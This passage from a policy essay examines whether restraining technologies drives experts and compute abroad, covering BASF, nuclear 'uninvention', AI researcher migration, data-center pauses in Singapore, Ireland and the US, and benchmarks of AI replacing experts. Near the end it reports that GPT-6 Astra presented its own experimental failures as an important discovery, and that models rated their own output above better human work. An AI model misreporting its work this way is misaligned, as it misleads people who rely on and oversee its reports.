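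BASF board member Stefan Marcinowski blamed the move on a lack of acceptance among European consumers, farmers and politicians, and said it made no business sense to keep investing in crops meant only for Europe. Deutsche Welle's *Giving in?* (2012) reports that BASF had fought for 13 years to get EU approval for Amflora, a potato that produces starch for industry. Opposition in Germany was so strong that the company's test fields needed constant guards. According to Chemistry World, Amflora was one of only two genetically modified crops that EU farmers were allowed to grow.

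Research remained legal, and BASF continued to do it in Europe. ISAAA's *BASF European Operations to Move to U.S* (2012) reports that the subsidiary's president, Peter Eckes, said the company was not pulling out completely and would strengthen its operations in Ghent and Berlin, citing the institutes, universities and scientists there. Skilled people thus gave BASF a reason to keep part of its business where it could hardly sell the product. If AI could do most of that research, a company in the same position would have less reason to stay. A restraining society might then lose the laboratories along with the headquarters, even if none of its scientists wanted to leave.

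North Carolina gained less than the headlines implied. The subsidiary had been there since 1998, and in February 2012 BASF announced a $33 million expansion of its research facilities there (BASF, 2012). Four years later, BASF decided to cut about 350 of its roughly 700 plant-biotechnology research jobs, including 140 in North America and 180 in Europe, and dropped projects that had proved too difficult or too expensive (BASF, 2016). A country that attracts a restricted industry also takes on the risk that the technology will fall short of expectations.

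### Can a society forget a technology?

Some societies give up a technology in the hope that the skill will disappear everywhere. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that this could partly happen even to the atomic bomb, contrary to the common view that it cannot be uninvented because the physics is in textbooks. They argue that designing and building nuclear weapons also takes tacit knowledge, which exists only in people. If the work stops and the designers die without training successors, that knowledge is lost, and a state that wanted the weapons back would have to repeat part of the original invention.

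The history of the atomic bomb offers some evidence that tacit knowledge matters. In 1945, a spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design. Soviet scientists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full backing, but they took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several British scientists had worked on it. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article on their research, concede that part of the Soviet delay came from producing the materials in a country devastated by war. The four years therefore overstate how much the lack of tacit knowledge slowed the Soviet project.

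They also accept that people willing to take short cuts might make a crude weapon fairly quickly, so they claim uninvention only in a qualified sense. The writer Jonathan Schell held that the world cannot erase the knowledge. Christopher Ford, in a paper quoted in Foreign Policy in Focus' *Can the genie of nuclear knowledge ever be put back*, concedes that Schell may be right but adds that relearning such a skill after a long absence can be very hard. The practical question is how long relearning takes, and AI could shorten that time.

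AI could weaken MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument most where experts could have explained what they know but never did. Before they retire, specialists in any field can talk through old decisions with an AI system, which can also learn from their notes, records and failed experiments. Their successors could then question it for decades.

Physical skill is harder to preserve. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that states that bought key equipment still needed time to learn to operate it. AI can suggest what to try next and reduce the number of failures, but someone still has to make each attempt, which takes time, materials and a place to work.

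In the 1990s, American weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi emphatically that their computer programs did not remove the need for human judgment. Those programs were tools for experienced designers, but AI can now suggest and weigh options in many kinds of technical work. The interviews are therefore weak evidence about what a future government could do without experienced staff.

With AI, then, a technology probably won't disappear just because people stop using it for a long time. AI does less to weaken the broader case for lasting disarmament. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats a weapons program as a large system of materials, skills, institutions and shared ideas about what the weapons mean, and argues that disarmament becomes hard to reverse when states dismantle the whole system. AI might restore some of the skills, but a government would still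 need materials and facilities, which inspectors can look for. If AI cut relearning from years to months, inspectors would have less time to find them. *Agreements Have a Clock* raises a similar problem for a pause in AI development.

To lose a dangerous skill for good, a society would therefore have to keep its experts' records away from AI models or control who can use the models trained on them. If it might change its mind, as Italy has begun to do, it should record what its experts know before they retire.

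### Disuse and departure

Much of the expertise lost in these cases does not show up in migration figures. Of the 42 Italian scientists Stivella studied, 32 never published on fission again, while only two of those he could trace changed affiliation. American stem cell research fell more than a third below its expected level in the first years of the restrictions, but emigration did not rise significantly. Plant scientists told Deutsche Welle that BASF's decision could discourage young people from entering their field. If so, the damage would come years later and would not show up as departures, because these people would never have joined the field.

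A restraining society that competes with a rival of similar strength is hurt more when experts leave than when their skills go unused. If ten experts move to the rival, the society loses ten and the rival gains ten, so the gap between them grows by 20. If ten experts stay but change fields, the gap grows by ten. But if the rival already has AI with the same skill, ten more experts add little to its strength, and the two kinds of loss are nearly equal. A government would then gain little by trying to stop its specialists from leaving, and would do better to keep a few of them in practice or make sure it has AI that can replace them.

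Three cases are too few to show how often bans drive experts away. They are also an unusual selection, because in each one either someone could trace the scientists or the company published its plans. The evidence on individual scientists comes from publications and misses most people in industry. Each restriction also left people a way to stay. American states funded research that the federal government would not, ENEA still had money for other subjects, and European laboratories could develop crops for other continents. The ten countries with tight limits on embryonic stem cell research add to the evidence, but only on publications.

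Technology bans do not always cause an exodus. These cases suggest that one is most likely when a national ban covers the research itself, when specialists cannot find similar work at home, and when foreign employers pay much better. If one country alone stopped advanced AI development in 2026, it would probably meet all three conditions, so its AI researchers might well leave in larger numbers than the specialists in these cases did.

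## Records of where AI researchers and data centers have gone

No country has yet banned advanced AI development, so nobody knows how many AI researchers such a ban would drive out. The available records show how researchers responded to weaker pressures, such as stricter visa rules and better jobs at home. Data centers offer a closer test because Singapore, Ireland and many American counties have paused new construction. Most of them wanted to protect their electricity and water supplies and meant to resume building later, so few of these pauses count as technological restraint. But companies that had planned to build there had to decide whether to wait or go elsewhere.

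### Where leading researchers work

NeurIPS is one of the most selective AI conferences, and Carnegie China, a branch of an American think tank, treats the researchers who publish there as a sample of the field's best. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced the careers of more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference. They define a researcher's country of origin as the country where they earned their first degree.

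| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| With a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, working in China | 57% | 69% |

The last two rows suggest that China's gain came mostly from researchers who took their first degree in China and work there, rather than from the migration out of the United States that the first two rows seem to show. These researchers made up about 26 percent of all authors in 2022 (46% × 57%) and about 39 percent in 2025 (57% × 69%), which accounts for 13 of the 14 points that China gained. Roughly half of the gain came from growth in the number of Chinese graduates in the field, and the other half from the larger proportion of them who work in China.

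People educated elsewhere account for only one or two percentage points of China's share. That fits IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), which reports that special visas and research grants have attracted few foreigners.

The United States still gains far more researchers than it loses. The Carnegie Endowment study puts its net gain at 2,145 people and China's net loss at 1,729. These figures cover whole careers rather than a single year, since they roughly match the difference between the number of authors working in each country and the number educated there. Only 13 percent of the authors earned their first degree in the United States, and 89 percent of those work there, so about two-thirds of the leading researchers in the country must have come from abroad. The United States has 30 Chinese-educated researchers for every American-educated one in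 China, down from 46 in 2022.

The number of NeurIPS authors working in the United States grew even as America's share fell. The conference accepted about 2,700 papers in 2022 and more than twice as many in 2025. If the number of authors per paper stayed the same, the number working in the United States rose by roughly 60 percent.

The two editions used different sampling methods. For 2022, MacroPolo, the think tank that then ran the project, took 186 papers at random and looked up their 867 authors, according to its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and probably more here because coauthors often share an employer. For 2025, Carnegie used AI tools to process the much larger group. Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the career histories came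 from OpenReview, where researchers enter their own details. If researchers in one country fill in their profiles more carefully than those in another, the shares will be slightly wrong.

The size of the American decline is also uncertain. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) puts the American share in 2022 at 42 percent, which would make the fall 8 points instead of 12. The direction of the change is more certain. In a separate count by The Economist, cited in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS in 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29 percent in 2019.

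None of these counts can isolate the effect of regulation. Ma and Yang suggest that Chinese graduates now find good AI jobs at home more easily and have more trouble getting American visas, neither of which is a restriction on AI.

Europe keeps only 60 percent of the AI researchers it educates, compared with 77 percent in South Korea, and ETH Zurich and Oxford have both dropped out of Carnegie's list of the top 30 institutions. Pay and the small number of large AI companies are more likely causes than the broad AI law that the European Union adopted in 2024. Europe became a slightly more attractive place to work between 2022 and 2025, even as the law came in. The University of Virginia's *Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Supply Chain* finds that nearly every American ally among the leading research countries loses more AI researchers than it gains, including Australia and Canada, where the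 EU's law does not apply.

### Settled researchers and new arrivals

Sheehan and Zhuang followed a sample of 100 researchers who had taken a first degree in China and were working at American institutions in 2019. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three worked in other countries.

These people had unusually strong reasons to leave. During those six years the American government delayed their visas and considered banning Chinese students altogether. Prosecutors charged several Chinese researchers in cases that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the government. Companies in China's growing AI industry also wanted to hire them. Nearly nine in ten stayed anyway, about the same proportion as among earlier Chinese doctoral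 students.

Even a few departures can matter. One of the ten who returned was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI in 2023. The company has raised more than a billion dollars, and many American startups now build on its open-weight Kimi models. The United States lost a founder but later gained access to some of his work because his company published it.

A restraining society could misread the 87 percent figure. Its established researchers might stay for years while the next generation of students chose other countries, and a count of departures would not show this. Waldinger found a similar delay in German universities, where the lasting damage came from the weaker scientists departments hired later.

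China no longer depends on people trained abroad to build strong models. In *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (June 2026), written for the Hoover Institution and Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart examined the 356 people who wrote seven major papers for the Chinese company DeepSeek. Of the 271 whose career histories they could establish, 145 (53.5 percent) had never worked or studied at an institution outside China. The same was true of ten of the 31 people who contributed to all seven papers.

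American training still seems to have helped. The 80 authors who had spent time at American institutions were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most now work in China. Most of the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States returned to China. Johnston and Zegart conclude that America has trouble keeping the people it trains.

That conclusion needs care because the DeepSeek study included only people who had written papers for the company, so a Chinese researcher who settled in California and never worked with DeepSeek could not appear in its data. Sheehan and Zhuang began with people who were already in the United States, so their sample is better for estimating how many leave. The DeepSeek study better shows that a company can become a leading AI developer with a staff educated mostly in its own country. Step 3 of the classic argument, in which the receiving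 country gains what migrants know, matters less to a rival that can already train its own experts.

### What the competition for researchers shows

Employers and governments are still competing hard for AI researchers. Kraus described American pay packages of more than $100 million, and Stan reports that Chinese AI and chip companies are giving their engineers shares to keep them. The American government has proposed a fee of $103,265 for each new H-1B visa, the main permit for skilled foreign workers. This fee is tiny compared with a star researcher's pay, but it could deter a company from hiring a promising graduate.

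All this is good evidence that researchers are valuable now. Companies with access to the best AI and the most compute would not pay so much for people if machines could already replace them. It is much weaker evidence of what researchers will be worth after full automation, because it does not separate the value of a discovery from the value of the person who makes it.

Suppose a company spends $20 billion a year on compute and a researcher finds a way to get 1 percent more out of it. The discovery is worth about $200 million a year, so a very large salary makes sense. If AI could make the same discovery using $5 million of compute, the discovery would be worth just as much, but no company would pay a person more than about $5 million to find it.

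High pay also fits opposite forecasts. A company may pay heavily because it expects to need researchers for decades, or because it expects AI to take over the work within a few years and wants the best people while they can still decide which company gets there first. In Restrepo's model, experts can earn their largest premium shortly before an algorithm learns the last of their tasks. AI already does part of the research at leading companies, so the second explanation isn't far-fetched.

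Long commitments would be more informative, though only about what people expect. An employer that promises ten years of pay, or a government that funds doctoral students who will not finish until the 2030s, is betting that human researchers will still be needed then.

### Singapore's pause and Johor's growth

In 2019 Singapore stopped approving new data centers without announcing it. Companies found out when they could no longer get permits, and government agencies acknowledged the pause only in late 2020, according to an industry history reposted by BeBeez. The government approved no new construction until 2022. A minister later told Parliament that data centers are "intensive users of water and electricity", according to iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand*. Singapore has little land and few energy sources of its own, and it wanted to reach net-zero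 emissions by 2050.

The pause capped Singapore's data centers at about 1,400 megawatts, measured by the electrical power they can draw, according to The Edge Singapore. Developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state across a short causeway. By February 2024, DC Byte (2024), a market research company, counted more than 1,500 megawatts there, including early-stage projects. Most of that capacity had appeared in the previous three years. Moody's put Johor's installed capacity at about 897 megawatts in May 2026, according to Bernama's *Johor Emerges As Cost-efficient Data Centre Alternative To Singapore*.

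Singapore began reopening to new data centres on a small scale in July 2022, with a pilot scheme in which companies competed for permission to build. A second round, which ran from December 2025 to March 2026, offered at least 200 megawatts to projects that met strict economic and environmental conditions. The credit-rating agency Fitch, quoted in Business Today's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026), says that applicants wanted far more and that much of the unmet demand will go to Johor.

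Singapore's pause on approvals could account for about half of the capacity that Johor had installed by May 2026. Singapore had been adding about 150 megawatts a year between 2015 and 2020, so at that rate, three years without approvals would have kept it from adding about 450 megawatts. Its continued rationing after 2022 could account for much of the other half of Johor's capacity. This is a rough estimate, since developers could still finish buildings that the government had approved before the pause.

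The same calculation cannot explain the current construction. NewPages' *Malaysia's data center capacity set to double by end-2026* cites an estimate by property company JLL that another 1,500 megawatts are under construction in Johor. That equals ten years of Singapore's earlier growth. Another 600 megawatts are under construction around Kuala Lumpur, which is about 300 kilometers from Singapore and benefits much less than Johor from proximity to it. A JLL manager says Johor has "moved beyond being a spillover market".

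Johor would have attracted some of this business even if Singapore had not paused new data centers. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Rise of Johor as Data Centre Hub* (2024) lists its abundant land, cheaper power and good cable connections to Singapore. Building in Singapore costs $14.53 per watt, more than anywhere except Tokyo, according to Morgan Lewis' *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call* (2026). At that price, a 100-megawatt site costs almost $1.5 billion.

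Whether the pause diverted a project probably depended on the type of computing involved. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that servers answering users' requests work best near those users, because distance causes delay, while a company can train a model almost anywhere. A bank's servers might well have stayed in Singapore if the government had allowed it, but a large training site would have gone wherever land and power were cheap. As AI training grew, the pause therefore mattered less relative to Johor's own advantages.

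Malaysia may not stay so open. Its federal and state governments are now trying to deal with the strain that data centers put on local resources, according to Mallesons' *Navigating data centre opportunities across APAC*. Malaysia's neighbor turned data centers away because of the same strain.

### What Singapore lost

Singapore lost the construction work, some technical jobs and the tax revenue that new sites would have brought, but it saved the electricity, water and land they would have used. Little changed for most users in Singapore, because a data center in Johor can serve them almost as fast as a local one.

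Singapore does not seem to have lost its AI researchers. In Carnegie's ranking of institutions, the National University of Singapore rose from 25th in 2022 to 13th in 2025, and Nanyang Technological University rose from 29th to 16th. Government funding and other factors surely caused this rise, but it shows that a country can limit data centers and still attract researchers, at least while they can rent compute elsewhere.

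The more serious loss is control. Malaysia can tax the sites, ration their power or demand access to what is on them, and Singapore can do little about it. Malaysia's bargaining position gets stronger once companies have sunk their money into Johor, a pattern known as the obsolescing bargain. Singapore still has 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity at home, which would be enough to keep hospitals, banks and the government running through a dispute, but a country with no data centers of its own would lack that reserve.

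Singapore's experience is therefore encouraging for a society that stops hosting compute but keeps using it, and has a friendly neighbor that wants the business. It is not encouraging for a society that wants to stop AI from being developed at all, because the computing Singapore turned away went ahead a few kilometers to the north.

### Dublin's freeze

In 2021 Ireland's regulator effectively stopped new data centers around Dublin from connecting to the grid, which could not keep up with demand. By 2024 data centers were using more than 22 percent of the country's electricity, according to Bisnow. The government reopened Dublin to new projects in January 2026, with a plan that encourages companies to build near renewable energy.

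Ireland's existing data centers stayed. KPMG's *Ireland's data centre policy reset* reports that Dublin still had Europe's second-largest cluster in the first half of 2025, with 1,150 megawatts to London's 1,189. Irish capacity grew by 9 percent that year, presumably because companies were finishing projects that already had a connection.

The Journal (2024) reports, however, that Amazon and Microsoft were looking to make new investments outside Ireland, and that none of the €35 billion Amazon was investing in European data centers went there. An industry group that included Microsoft's representatives had warned a minister that customers would "go elsewhere". The companies behind the warning wanted the freeze lifted, but Amazon's spending partly supports it.

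Part of the shift would have happened anyway. Oxford Economics' *The rural shift in Europe's data centre development* (2026) finds that construction across Europe is moving from old centers, including London, Frankfurt and Dublin, to the Nordic countries and cities such as Madrid and Warsaw. Ireland also lost a project before the freeze. According to Simmons & Simmons' *What's the future for Ireland's data centres?*, Apple planned an €850 million data center in Athenry in 2015, dropped it in 2018 after legal challenges, and then invested in other countries.

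During the freeze, Irish electricians, fitters and welders who had become expert at building data centers were still in demand abroad. Bloomberg Government's *Ireland Is Trying to Get Back on the Data Center Bandwagon* (2026) describes them passing through Dublin Airport every few weeks on their way to sites across Europe. They kept their homes and families in Ireland, so the country had experienced builders available when it reopened to data centers. A surgeon or a programmer in a restraining society might make similar arrangements, if the law at home allowed it.

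### American pauses in 2026

On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first American state to pause large data centers. Her order stops projects that need more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects on the power grid, water and air. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that large power users, including data centers, were seeking more than 12 gigawatts of grid connections in the state. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). Oregon followed in October with what the trade publication DCD calls a de facto moratorium.

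There is little evidence so far that these pauses have moved projects elsewhere. A developer withdrew a planned 250-megawatt site near Apex, North Carolina, after the town adopted a one-year pause, according to *Where the compute goes when the moratorium lands (part 1)*, a blog post by Iceotope, which sells cooling equipment. But the cancellation doesn't show that the same capacity opened somewhere else. In New York, industry representatives told Long and Webb (*‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, 2026) that they worried less about the state itself than about others copying it.

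Some developers have fought to stay. Hill County, outside Dallas, paused new data center projects in May after several builders approached it within weeks. One commissioner complained that the builders had found "a sweet spot" in a state with limited rules, according to Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026). The Texas Tribune reports that a developer sued for $100 million and that the county withdrew the pause two weeks after adopting it. The developer then dropped the case in return for $100,000 in legal fees.

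Another company is suing Chatham County, North Carolina, because it had already spent more than $11 million on a 750-megawatt project, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. Both companies could have left, but suing was cheaper than starting again. Lawsuits give companies a way to break local restraint that an individual researcher rarely has.

Local pauses on data center construction resemble the American restrictions on stem cell funding, because a developer can move to another county much as a scientist could move to California. Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national pause, under which companies would have to wait or build abroad.

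### Data centers overseas

Many American companies are already looking abroad for places to build data centers. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, a September 2026 analysis by the Arab Gulf States Institute, cites polls in which the share of Americans opposed to data centers in their area rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months. Grid connections in the United States can take years, and the country imports most of its large transformers. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates offer cheap energy, quick permits and government funding.

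Brookings describes the risks an American government would take by letting companies build their most advanced data centers there. The paper is the first in a longer project that Google's charitable arm helps pay for, and it does not yet estimate how likely any of the risks are.

The most immediate danger is theft or sabotage. A single site can hold a company's chips, software and model weights, so one spy or disloyal employee could take or damage an unusual amount. Even a friendly government may have the legal power to make a company hand over data or change how it operates. A host country could also use its data centers as leverage in a diplomatic dispute, because the United States would need years to replace them.

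The United States also has leverage over the Gulf states, which depend on it for chips, as CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* points out. If Washington stopped selling new chips, a host country would have to get what it wanted before its existing ones became outdated.

Physical attack is the risk to data centers with the clearest evidence. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East. More than six months later, Amazon's sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). According to the same report, OpenAI had not signed its lease at a planned five-gigawatt complex in the Emirates, though officials had announced it as the first tenant. In October, Ukrainian drones disabled three data centers owned by Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, after Russian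 strikes on Ukrainian data centers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

Compute that moves abroad ends up in a few large buildings at publicly known locations, where an enemy could destroy it with a few cheap drones. Emigrating researchers don't expose a country to this kind of loss, because their knowledge is spread across many homes and offices.

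A country usually loses a researcher's work when the researcher joins a foreign company, but an American company that builds a data center in Abu Dhabi still owns the machines and can run them for customers at home. A country that restricts construction may therefore keep most of the economic benefit in peacetime and notice the disadvantage only in a war or a dispute.

For a society that wants to slow AI down, however, building data centers abroad defeats the purpose, because the models still get trained, in a place where its inspectors have no authority. The Gulf states can host this training only with American chips, so Washington could prevent it by attaching conditions to chip sales. Singapore makes no advanced AI chips, so it had no such power over data centers in Johor.

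### How fast compute is growing

A society loses more by pausing if others build more in the meantime. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold.

If the world's total stock of AI compute also grows 2.5-fold a year and a country's own stock stays the same, the country's share would fall to 40 percent of its original level after one year. After three years, the length of Singapore's pause, it would be 1/2.5³, or about 6 percent, of the original level. A country that began with a tenth of the world's AI compute would then have less than one percent.

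Singapore's three-year pause on new data centers came before this boom, when AI was a small part of the business. The same pause would hurt the country far more now, unless it could keep renting compute from abroad. A one-year pause such as New York's matters much less to the United States, because builders can put data centers in other states.

Capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew even faster than compute overall, according to Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026), largely because newer chips do this work much better. Epoch expects that pace to slow. Until it does, a country that keeps its old chips falls behind in running agents faster than the overall compute figures imply, and it would need those agents to replace departed experts.

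The largest AI data center operating in September 2026 was Colossus 2, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers, according to Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. That is about two-thirds of Singapore's cap and slightly more than the total capacity installed in Johor as of May. One company's choice of site can now shift as much capacity as Johor built in seven years.

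### What moved and what stayed

Researchers and data centers have followed more similar patterns than the theory of exit would suggest. Most of those already in place stayed, including Chinese researchers with jobs in the United States and servers in Dublin. Change came mainly from newcomers, as students chose Chinese universities and employers over American ones and data center developers chose Johor over Singapore.

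Researchers and data centers stayed where they were for different reasons. Of the 87 researchers who stayed in the United States, 41 work for companies and 40 are professors. Those positions are hard to match in another country, even for people the host government has treated badly. Many presumably also had families there. A data center stays because nobody can move the building or its power supply, and because its customers are nearby.

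Chips lose value much faster than the United States has lost researchers. The country lost 13 of 100 researchers in six years, or about 2.3 percent a year. At that rate it would take 30 years to lose half of them. At the rate of depreciation that Trammell and Patel cite, chips lose half their value in about two years, even if they stay where they are. If a restraining society stopped buying chips, its compute would therefore decline long before ordinary emigration had taken most of its researchers.

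A ban on AI development would drive researchers out faster than visa delays did, because it would end their work. But even if ten times as many left each year, half would remain after two and a half years, and by then the chips would have lost more than half their value.

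## Tests of whether AI can do an expert's work

If a restraining society keeps access to enough compute, it can try to replace its departing experts with AI. Whether this works depends on which parts of their job AI can do. Take a senior virologist:

| Function | What the virologist does | Have researchers tested AI at it? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Interprets a strange laboratory result | Yes, widely |
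| Carrying out projects | Takes a study from plan to finished report | Yes, for work on a computer |
| Choosing what to work on | Decides which virus deserves three years of effort | Only in part |
| Hands-on practice | Keeps cell cultures alive | Very little outside simulations |
| Training successors | Turns students into virologists | Hardly at all |

In most tests, people set the task, supplied the information and judged the result. A country whose specialists have left may have nobody to do this, so a high score by an AI doesn't prove that the country can manage without them.

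### Answering questions

On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents consult one another like a panel of doctors. The study used 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, explains the method. The doctor or AI decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis, while a separate language model holds the patient's file and reveals information on request.

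MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83 percent of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36 percent with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

The physicians were generalists working alone. *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, points out that hospitals usually send cases this hard to specialists or teams. The study therefore does not show that AI beats the best human care. But generalists are the right comparison for a country that has lost its specialists, because they are the doctors its patients would otherwise see. If the results carried over to real hospitals, such a country could more than double its diagnostic accuracy on the hardest cases.

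The simulation's results may not carry over fully to real hospitals. In the simulation, a biopsy result arrives as soon as someone asks for it, whereas in a hospital somebody has to take the tissue. The study also did not measure whether patients got better. Microsoft plans to test the system on real patients at a Boston hospital but has not given a start date.

Most of the improvement came from the underlying AI models, which Microsoft did not build. The system did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In the 2025 paper, Microsoft's way of organizing the agents raised the accuracy of various companies' models by an average of 11 percentage points. A country with good programmers could probably copy this method, but it would still need someone's model.

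Mathematics is a purer case of answering questions, since it requires no patient or laboratory. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore at least partly succeeded on about 9 percent of them, and worked faster than any mathematics department could.

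A country without mathematicians could use some of these results immediately. About 45 percent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to a November 2026 post by the Xena Project, a group that promotes such proofs. Somebody has to read the argument in the rest. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after posting them because of a sign error. A reader needs to know the subject to catch a mistake like that. Even when a computer has checked the proof, a person has to decide whether the theorem is the one the country needed.

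### Carrying out projects

Much of an expert's value lies in finishing long pieces of work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly as freelancers, including architectural designs, games, videos and data analyses. The projects had taken a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9. AI agents received the same brief and files as the professional, and three evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's.

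In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Some agents delivered eight-second videos when the client wanted eight minutes, or drew a house that looked different from one view to the next. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

Suppose a country had 100 specialists doing this kind of work and 90 emigrated. If AI took over 41 percent of the projects and the ten remaining specialists worked on the others, the country would keep about half its output. With the best agent of October 2025, it would have kept about an eighth.

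This estimate is probably too generous. The projects AI can do tend to be the smaller ones. The best agent in 2025 completed 2.5 percent of the projects, which accounted for 1.2 percent of the total value. Mazeika and colleagues also left out work that involves talking to clients, working in a team or doing anything physical, which is much of what a doctor or an engineer does.

The country would also have to know which 41 percent of the projects had succeeded. The evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes to judge a project, so one remaining expert could in principle check about 150 projects in the time it takes to complete one. But the evaluators had a professional's finished version to compare with the AI's. A country that had lost its specialists would not have one, so checking would take longer and require more skill.

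Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. Its October 2026 round used 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a model passed a task only if it met every requirement that Epoch would apply to an employee. The two best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average, so Epoch would have rejected their work or sent it back.

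Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard on any task in the November round. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, though they score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Two Claude models matched an outside contractor at analyzing a data center.

A few tasks from one research group are a small sample, and the pass mark is strict. A report that met 82 percent of the requirements might still be useful to a country with no analysts left, but whether it was safe to use would depend on what was wrong with the rest. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. A minister reading the summary would not notice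 this error, though someone who knew the field probably would.

Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one expert engineer, supervising Claude, took 11 days to rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in another programming language. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code. A country could lose most of a software team and still do a job like this, as long as that engineer stayed. But a rewrite is unusually easy to check, because the new program can be compared with the old one.

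AI does less well without a supervisor. Epoch AI had models rebuild real programs from scratch, working alone for up to weeks at a time, and the best model had scored 56 percent by July 2026 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

### Choosing what to work on

AI companies are the best place to look for AI that directs research, since they have the strongest models and a strong incentive to use them. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code contributed in September 2026, according to an October securities filing reported by Infobae. But the company estimated that Claude led only 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August. One likely reason is that leading research involves deciding what to try, while much of the coding carries out decisions someone has already made.

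The 26 percent figure comes from a September 2026 post by Anthropic on measuring the pace of AI development. The company used its own models to rate how far Claude had led the work, which people still supervised. These ratings could easily be biased, since Hong found that models rated their own output above better work by people. The figure is also a share of the work and gives little indication of its importance. The 74 percent that people led could include nearly all the decisions about which problems the company should study.

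The increase is more informative than the level. In February, Claude led less than 1 percent of the work. A rater that was equally generous in both months would have inflated both figures, so the increase would be misleading only if the rater or the kind of work changed. An AI researcher who emigrates in 2027 may therefore take away a smaller share of what the employer needs than one who left in 2025.

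AI could also make the loss of a few people more damaging. If one researcher supervises AI that does the work of ten, losing that researcher stops all of that work until someone else can take over. This is the weak-link problem from the economic models, and it would explain why companies with the best AI still pay researchers so much.

Epoch's tests suggest that AI is still weak at choosing. In October, models proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In November, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. A country that had lost its senior scientists could use AI to list many possible projects but would get little help from it in deciding which to fund.

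Epoch AI has also drafted a list of more than sixty tasks in AI research, and its researchers used their own judgment to rate each from 0 to 5 by how far AI automates it. A government worried about losing a profession could make a similar list for that profession, and would learn more from it than from an average score on someone else's benchmark.

### Why checking matters so much

A computer can often check results in mathematics and programming very easily, which is not true of research planning or design. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*.

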